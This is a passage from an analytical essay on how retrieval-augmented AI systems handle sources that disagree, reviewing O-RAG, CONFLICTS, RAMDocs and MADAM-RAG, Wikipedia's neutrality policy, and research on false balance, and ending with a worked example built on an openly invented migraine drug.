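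The results for groups of authors were mixed. Average coverage of sellers' revenue bands fell from 78.3% with the ordinary system to 68.1% with O-RAG, but among documents that mentioned the topic, it rose from 42.9% to 47.0%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the ordinary system looked more representative only because it returned many irrelevant posts from a wide range of sellers. This is convincing, since an irrelevant post by a small seller doesn't show what small sellers think about the question. But O-RAG also returned 43% more relevant documents, and a larger set will usually include more bands whatever the method.

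Agrawal and colleagues chose topics on which opinion was divided, four on the forum and 15 in the hotel reviews. They acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. When nearly everyone agrees on a topic, there are fewer differing views for an ordinary search to miss.

### Whether a forum's proportions are the right target

Whether a system represents opinion fairly depends on what it aims to do and whose opinions count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction for AI models in general. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites three possible aims proposed by Sorensen and colleagues. "Overton" pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers, "steerable" pluralism means taking a perspective on request, and "distributional" pluralism means matching the proportions of opinion in a population. BERDS mostly tests the first, PIR the second and O-RAG the third.

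Including rare views can conflict with representing views in proportion when only a few documents reach the model. A view held by 5% of a forum has a 23% chance of appearing among five posts chosen at random. Guaranteeing it one of the five places would give it 20% of the set, four times its share of the forum. A system could avoid the conflict by retrieving the rare view and stating how rare it is, but it would need a good estimate of the proportions.

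Agrawal and colleagues get their estimate by treating the corpus as a sample of the population, but a lot of evidence contradicts that assumption. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* summarises research in which a small, active minority writes most political posts and holds more extreme opinions than the general population. In the news comments studied in *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), most commenters posted only once or twice. A method that counts documents gives a seller with forty posts forty times the weight of a seller with one. Counting each author once would be an easy improvement, but it would still leave out people who never post.

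Reviews have a similar bias. *The polarity of online reviews*, which covers more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms, finds that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews. Suppose that 100 of a hotel's 1,000 guests are unhappy, 800 are satisfied and 100 are delighted. If 30% of the unhappy and delighted guests write reviews but only 5% of the satisfied ones do, the hotel gets 30 reviews from unhappy guests, 40 from satisfied guests and 30 from delighted guests. If these opinions are scored −20, 0 and +20, the distribution of reviews is a distance of 8 from the distribution of all guests' opinions. A search that reproduced the reviews perfectly would still have that error, which is larger than any improvement in the O-RAG table.

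The choice of site also affects the range of opinions retrieved. *The Platform Matters* (Han and Anderson, 2025) studied hotel customers who had answered a satisfaction survey and were then asked to post a review on TripAdvisor or Google Travel. Both the likelihood of posting and the rating depended on the platform. The same guests could therefore produce two different distributions of ratings, either of which might be taken for the true one.

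Votes can reveal some of the opinions that people don't post. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users about views that fitted their community and views that didn't. They would have upvoted 65.8% of the fitting views that they wouldn't have posted. Overall, though, they were likely to upvote 83.0% of views that fitted and 65.4% of those that didn't, so votes also favour the community's prevailing opinion.

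Planted posts also distort the proportions of opinions. Counting authors instead of posts would limit the influence of someone who posts repeatedly from one account, but not of someone who runs fifty accounts.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) proposes a way to represent many overlapping groups at once. The designer must specify the reference distribution separately, and the paper warns that any bias in it carries over to the results. A survey could provide that distribution instead of the forum. This would correct the weights of views that appear in both the survey and the forum, but a search still couldn't retrieve a view that nobody had posted.

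An accurate count of opinions doesn't show which claims are true. If a third of the posts about parcels quote last year's rate, a proportional answer would give that rate a third of the space. O-RAG records what kind of evidence a post offers but doesn't check whether the post is true. Its sentiment score also captures only part of an opinion. If one business owner hates a tax because it is too high and another because it is too low, both would score −30, so a search that returned only the first owner's side could still have a distance of zero.

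One version of the objective adds a further problem. Agrawal and colleagues first propose that a system should minimise this quantity:

distance from the population's opinions − weight × entropy of the answer's opinions

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and the entropy term is meant to discourage artificial consensus. Suppose 90% of a population oppose a policy. An answer that puts opposition at 85% and one that puts it at 95% are equally far from the truth, but the first gets a better score because it is more even. With a large enough weight on entropy, an even split would score better than the correct figure. On a factual dispute, that would be false balance. The later, unified objective drops the entropy term, and O-RAG doesn't optimise either formula directly. But the tests still count a wider spread of sentiment as an improvement, without checking whether it is wider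 than the spread in the corpus.

These weaknesses do little harm in a summary of guests' opinions of a hotel breakfast, but they matter more in health and politics, which Agrawal and colleagues didn't test. In early 2021, a system that represented vaccine discussions in proportion to what people posted would have passed on both the reports of late periods and the infertility claim. Political campaigns have more reason than most hotels to organise their supporters' posts. A better test would also be easiest to set up in politics, because many of the BERDS questions come from Pew Research Center surveys. Those surveys record how many people chose each answer, so researchers could compare a retrieved set with the opinions of a population instead of with the corpus it came from.

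## Answering when the sources disagree

When a search returns documents that disagree, the model has to decide whether one of them is wrong or they express different opinions. If two sellers disagree about whether parcel rates are fair, treating the disagreement as an error would leave out one seller's view. But if one document gives last year's rate and another gives the current one, the model should not present the old rate as a valid alternative.

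### Sorting disagreements by kind

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort disagreements between sources into categories and specify a different kind of answer for each. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each. They took the questions from existing collections where disagreement was likely, such as collections of questions whose answers change quickly. Two annotators independently read the results for each question and chose a category, then settled any differences by discussion. A third annotator reviewed the outcome.

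| Kind of disagreement | Questions | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without making them a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Say that the sources disagree and summarise each view neutrally |
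| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Buses may be faster in one city and cars in another, so the transport answers are complementary. Another question in the dataset is whether humans are fundamentally good or fundamentally evil, and those answers conflict because nobody can reasonably believe both.

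The fasting question is hard to classify because only some of its passages seem to conflict. One passage reports that a few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, and another advises people with diabetes against the diet. Someone could accept both, because a diet can help some patients and still be too risky to recommend to all of them. A third passage calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, which is harder to reconcile with the advice against it. A system that gives the whole question one label will treat even the compatible passages as a debate.

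### Telling the model which kind it faces

Cattan and colleagues compared several prompts. The ordinary one contained only the question and the search results. In a two-step version, the model predicted the kind of disagreement and then used its prediction to write the answer. A third version included the annotators' label for the kind of disagreement. Another model then graded whether each answer met the requirements for that kind of disagreement.

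Across six set-ups, using models from 2024 and 2025, an average of 64.5% of answers met the requirement with the ordinary prompt, 73.5% with the model's own prediction of the category and 88.7% with the annotators' label. The best model predicted the right category only 65.3% of the time, so wrong labels probably explain much of the gap between 73.5% and 88.7%. The grading model agreed with human judgements only 89% of the time, so even perfect answers might lose about a tenth of the marks, and 88.7% may be close to the highest possible score.

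The averages hide a large difference between categories. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on:

| Kind of disagreement | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the kind | Model receives the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
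| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Without guidance, the model handled barely a third of the conflicting opinions as required. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of its failures and found answers that gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. The model can therefore leave out a forum post's viewpoint even when the post has passed the blocklist, the search and the re-ranker.

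The two-step prompt also made nearly all of its gain on questions where the sources held conflicting opinions. It did slightly worse where the sources agreed, on about six of the 161 questions. The usual error there was to hedge or to mention other possible answers when there was only one.

Checking citations would have missed most of these failures, because an answer can report only one side of a dispute and still have a correct citation for every sentence. In every setup, the search results supported at least 88% of the factual sentences.

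### Whether CONFLICTS discards opinions

For questions of opinion, CONFLICTS requires a neutral summary of the different views, and the 36.2% score shows how often a model failed to provide one. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore wrong about these questions when they object that the dataset concentrates on "conflict resolution rather than preserving perspective diversity". With the complementary questions included, half of the dataset (230 of 458 questions) calls for more than one answer.

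The objection is stronger for the proportional representation that Agrawal and colleagues want. The required behaviour does not include reporting how common each view is, so a summary could pass even if it gave one person's unusual view as much space as a view shared by a hundred sellers. CONFLICTS also supplies the search results, so a model is not penalised for omitting a view that the search never found. Cattan and colleagues write of presenting "authoritative perspectives", which a designer could take as permission to remove forum posts before the model writes its summary.

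Another problem is that the category combines disputes about values, such as the question about good and evil, with disputes about research, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. A neutral summary suits disputes about values. In disputes about research, the retrieved pages may disagree even though the evidence is clear overall. If ten large trials point one way and a small one points the other, a neutral summary of two conflicting pages would mislead readers.

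### Why the annotators found only five false sources

Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines demote or block low-quality pages before they reach the top ten results. If so, the five cases don't show that a system doesn't need a filter, because Google had already applied one. A company that indexes a forum directly doesn't have that protection.

The way they built the dataset probably lowered the number too. They didn't choose questions likely to attract false claims, and annotators looked for sources that contradicted each other, so a false claim repeated on every page would have counted as no conflict. A false claim about a disputed treatment could also have counted as a conflicting opinion.

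In the published example of misinformation, a page said that season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on May 30, 2017, the day it actually ended. This is a minor error, very different from planted text about a supplement. Five cases are also too few for a separate score, so CONFLICTS provides little evidence of how well a model resists false documents.

### Keeping several right answers and rejecting a false one

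To test that resistance, researchers have to add the false documents themselves. Wang, Prasad and colleagues did this in RAMDocs (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, 2025), a dataset that Zhou later used to compare models' reactions to individual documents. It has 500 ambiguous questions, many about names shared by more than one person or thing. For example, the question of when Michael Jordan was born has two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name.

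The average question has 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents. About 3.8 of these support a right answer, and the rest are false or irrelevant. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the right answer in a retrieved document with a plausible wrong one, such as 1998. A model's answer counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. A model therefore fails if it reports every year it finds, because that includes 1998, or if it reports only the best-supported year, because that leaves out the professor's.

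Their method, MADAM-RAG, makes copies of a model debate the documents:

1. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers. It works out which ones concern different people and which contradict each other, then writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and keeps or revises its own.
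4. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. The aggregator's last answer goes to the user.

After the first round, each agent therefore works from three things:

agent's answer in round t = f(question, its own document, combined answer and explanation from round t − 1)

Each agent has only one document, so in the first round three pages about the basketball player can't crowd out the single page about the professor.

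The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions each method answered correctly. Astute RAG, an earlier method, sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
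| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

The debate beat a single prompt by only two to six percentage points, and it can take about 20 model calls per question instead of one. It gained 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and comes with contradictory documents. Current models would probably score higher with any of these methods.

With GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG scored 15% on a set of ambiguous questions with no planted falsehoods, compared with 51.5% for a single prompt. This is probably because it picks one group of documents and discards the right answers in other groups. A method designed to remove false documents can therefore make answers much worse when the disagreement is legitimate.

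Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. They first used only true documents, with one supporting one right answer and up to three supporting the other. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, while MADAM-RAG's stayed fairly steady. They then took questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents that promoted the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it remained the highest of the three.

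In the first test, a good system protects an answer that only one document supports, while in the second it must reject an answer that three documents support. A system can't do both by counting documents, so it has to rely on what else the documents contain or on what the model learned in training. The model's training won't have covered a new first-hand report, and an agent that has to defend the report against several official pages may well concede.

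The aggregator also made errors less common at the expense of some correct answers. It raised the share of reported answers that were right, but slightly lowered the share of right answers that were reported. Wang and colleagues consider this a good trade because a false answer could do more harm than a missing one. That is reasonable for birth years, but less clearly so for someone in May 2020 who was still breathless after six weeks and needed the missing answer.

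RAMDocs doesn't show whether such a debate would preserve opinions. The two birth years belong to different people, so they are complementary in Cattan and colleagues' sense. When sellers disagree about the same fee, the aggregator can't reconcile their views this way, and repeated rounds of revision might push the agents towards an agreement that the sellers never reached.

### Answers modelled on Wikipedia

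An older approach is to decide in advance what a balanced answer must contain. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at Google to do this, based on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. The researchers wanted an alternative to chatbots that refused questions like whether abortion should be legal. Their system took arguments from ProCon, a Britannica website whose editors compile arguments for and against on 72 controversial topics. The model had to write up every argument it received and add none of its own.

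When the model's output included some randomness, 20% of its answers contained an error, such as a missing or invented argument. Chang and colleagues trained another model to detect these errors. Given a faulty answer and a clean one, it rated the faulty one as more suspect 95.3% of the time for invented arguments and 90.5% for missing ones. It did much worse on less clear-cut errors, such as an argument that the answer only partly covered or attributed to the wrong side. A search system could use a similar check to compare its answer with the posts it retrieved. This would catch a view that the model left out of its answer, but not one that the search had missed.

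Wikipedia requires articles to represent, fairly and proportionately, "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources", so an article must show where those sources disagree. Editors judge a view's prominence by its coverage in reliable sources, not by public opinion, so a view that is common on forums but absent from them gets no space. Editors also generally leave out the views of tiny minorities.

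The source condition came later. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, quotes his January 2002 draft of the policy, which said that articles should "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The sentence didn't mention reliable sources.

Wikipedia's current sourcing guideline treats user-generated content as generally unacceptable. That covers forums, personal blogs, social media and most wikis, including Reddit, Facebook, TikTok and Wikipedia itself. Editors can make exceptions for established experts whose work in the field has already appeared with reliable publishers. They can also cite people's posts, within limits, as evidence about those people. Bias alone doesn't rule a source out, and an article can report a columnist's opinion if it names the columnist. Wikipedia therefore filters by publisher and keeps subjective text, which is roughly the opposite of filtering by tone.

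An AI system that followed this guideline would be well protected against the peptide sellers' spam. It would also have ignored patients' posts about long Covid until newspapers and journals covered them. The delay would have been only a few weeks, because newspapers were reporting slow recoveries by April 2020. A delay that short does little harm to an encyclopedia, but it matters to someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

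Chang and colleagues' system left out the policy's requirement of proportion. It always used the same number of arguments on each side, however strong the evidence for either. Chang and colleagues warn that a wrong choice between "many experts" and "a few experts" could elevate fringe arguments.

### How paired quotations distort a consensus

A designer might hope to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and stating how many people hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested nearly this approach. Participants saw how a panel of real experts had divided on a question. In one version, film critics had reviewed a film, and in another, economists had agreed or disagreed with a statement about policy. The experts were nearly unanimous on some questions and split on others.

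The control group saw only the counts. The other group also saw two comments, and knew that one came from the experts in favour and the other from those against. The counts already showed how the panel had divided, so the comments shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate of how far the experts agreed.

People who read the paired comments thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished less clearly between near-unanimous panels and split ones. They were also less likely to think that a strong consensus was enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Koehler suggests several possible causes, such as a tendency to picture two equal camps after reading two opposing comments, but the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them.

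Quotation is the most natural way for AI answers to preserve first-hand accounts, but it can mislead readers about how widely a view is held. An answer could give the correct percentage of doctors who support a treatment, quote one on each side, and still leave readers thinking that the profession is divided.

A clear statement of the consensus still helps. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which participants gave less weight to climate-change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised what most experts think. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because he gave everyone the numbers and varied the comments, whereas the Northwestern researchers varied the statement. Together, the two results suggest that an answer should state the consensus without setting one quotation from each side next to it.

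Some journalists already try something similar. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe ways to weight each position by the evidence for it, such as inviting more supporters of a scientific consensus than deniers to a discussion. An AI answer could do this by giving most of its space to the main finding and a sentence to the dissent.

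*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution and found that they did not retreat into false balance when users expressed doubt. But a sceptical web page among the search results may affect a model differently from a sceptical user, and Google's AI Overviews sometimes showed false balance about 15-minute cities.

Sorting disagreements by kind could even make this worse. If one of ten retrieved pages denies that vaccines work, a model may label the question "conflicting opinions" and then write the neutral summary that label requires. To prevent this, the label would have to depend on the state of the evidence as well as on whether the retrieved pages disagree.

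### A question about a dose and a side effect

Many questions involve more than one kind of disagreement between sources. Suppose someone taking a migraine drug asks, "Can I take 100 mg if 50 mg isn't working, and does the tiredness wear off?" The drug and figures in this example are invented.

| What the search finds | Part of the question | How the answer should use it |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine regulator's 2026 leaflet sets a limit of 50 mg a day | Dose | As the limit |
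| A hospital page from 2021 gives 75 mg | Dose | As an outdated figure |
| Four people on a forum say they took 100 mg and felt fine | Dose | Not as evidence of safety |
| In a trial of 400 patients, 12% reported tiredness | Tiredness | To show how common it is |
| On the forum, 18 people say the tiredness faded within three weeks and 7 say it didn't | Tiredness | As differing experiences, with both counts |

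A system that gave one label to the whole question would get half of it wrong. If it treated everything as a factual conflict, it might drop the seven people whose tiredness lasted. If it treated everything as a difference of opinion, it might say that views on the safe dose range from 50 to 100 mg. The system should therefore split the question first, sort the sources for each part, and then write something like this:

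> The maximum dose is 50 mg a day (*official leaflet, 2026*). Some older pages give 75 mg, but that figure is out of date. If 50 mg isn't helping, your doctor or pharmacist can advise you about other treatments. In a trial of 400 patients, about one in eight reported tiredness (*clinical trial*). It may wear off. Of 25 people who described it on a patient forum, 18 said it faded within three weeks and 7 said it didn't (*unverified personal accounts; people who post may not be typical*).

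The four people who took 100 mg may be telling the truth. Their posts still can't show that the dose is safe, because four people could easily take it without having a serious side effect, and anyone who was harmed may not have posted. Quoting one of them next to the leaflet would also risk the effect that Koehler found, by making the limit look like one side of an argument. If the user had asked about those posts, the answer should have explained why they don't establish that the dose is safe.

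The forum is the only source on how long the tiredness lasts, so blocking it would remove that information, though the advice on the dose would remain. If the forum were kept without labels, readers couldn't tell whether a claim came from a trial or a forum thread.

Labels may not change readers' beliefs much. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated their belief in scientific claims that someone disputed. The average rating was 5.94 when that person had relevant expertise and 6.24 when they didn't. This difference is small, given that individual ratings typically varied by about two points. Whether that person had a conflict of interest made no statistically significant difference.

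That experiment concerned people in a scientific dispute, so readers may respond differently to labels in an AI answer. But it suggests that a tag such as "not verified" will have little effect by itself, and that a tag revealing a poster's link to the manufacturer might have even less. The labels can also affect the model, since models already tend to discount social-media sources. Putting the most important information in the sentence itself is therefore safer, as in "of 25 people who described it on a patient forum". Readers can't skip it as easily as a tag, and it stays with the claim if someone copies the answer into a message.
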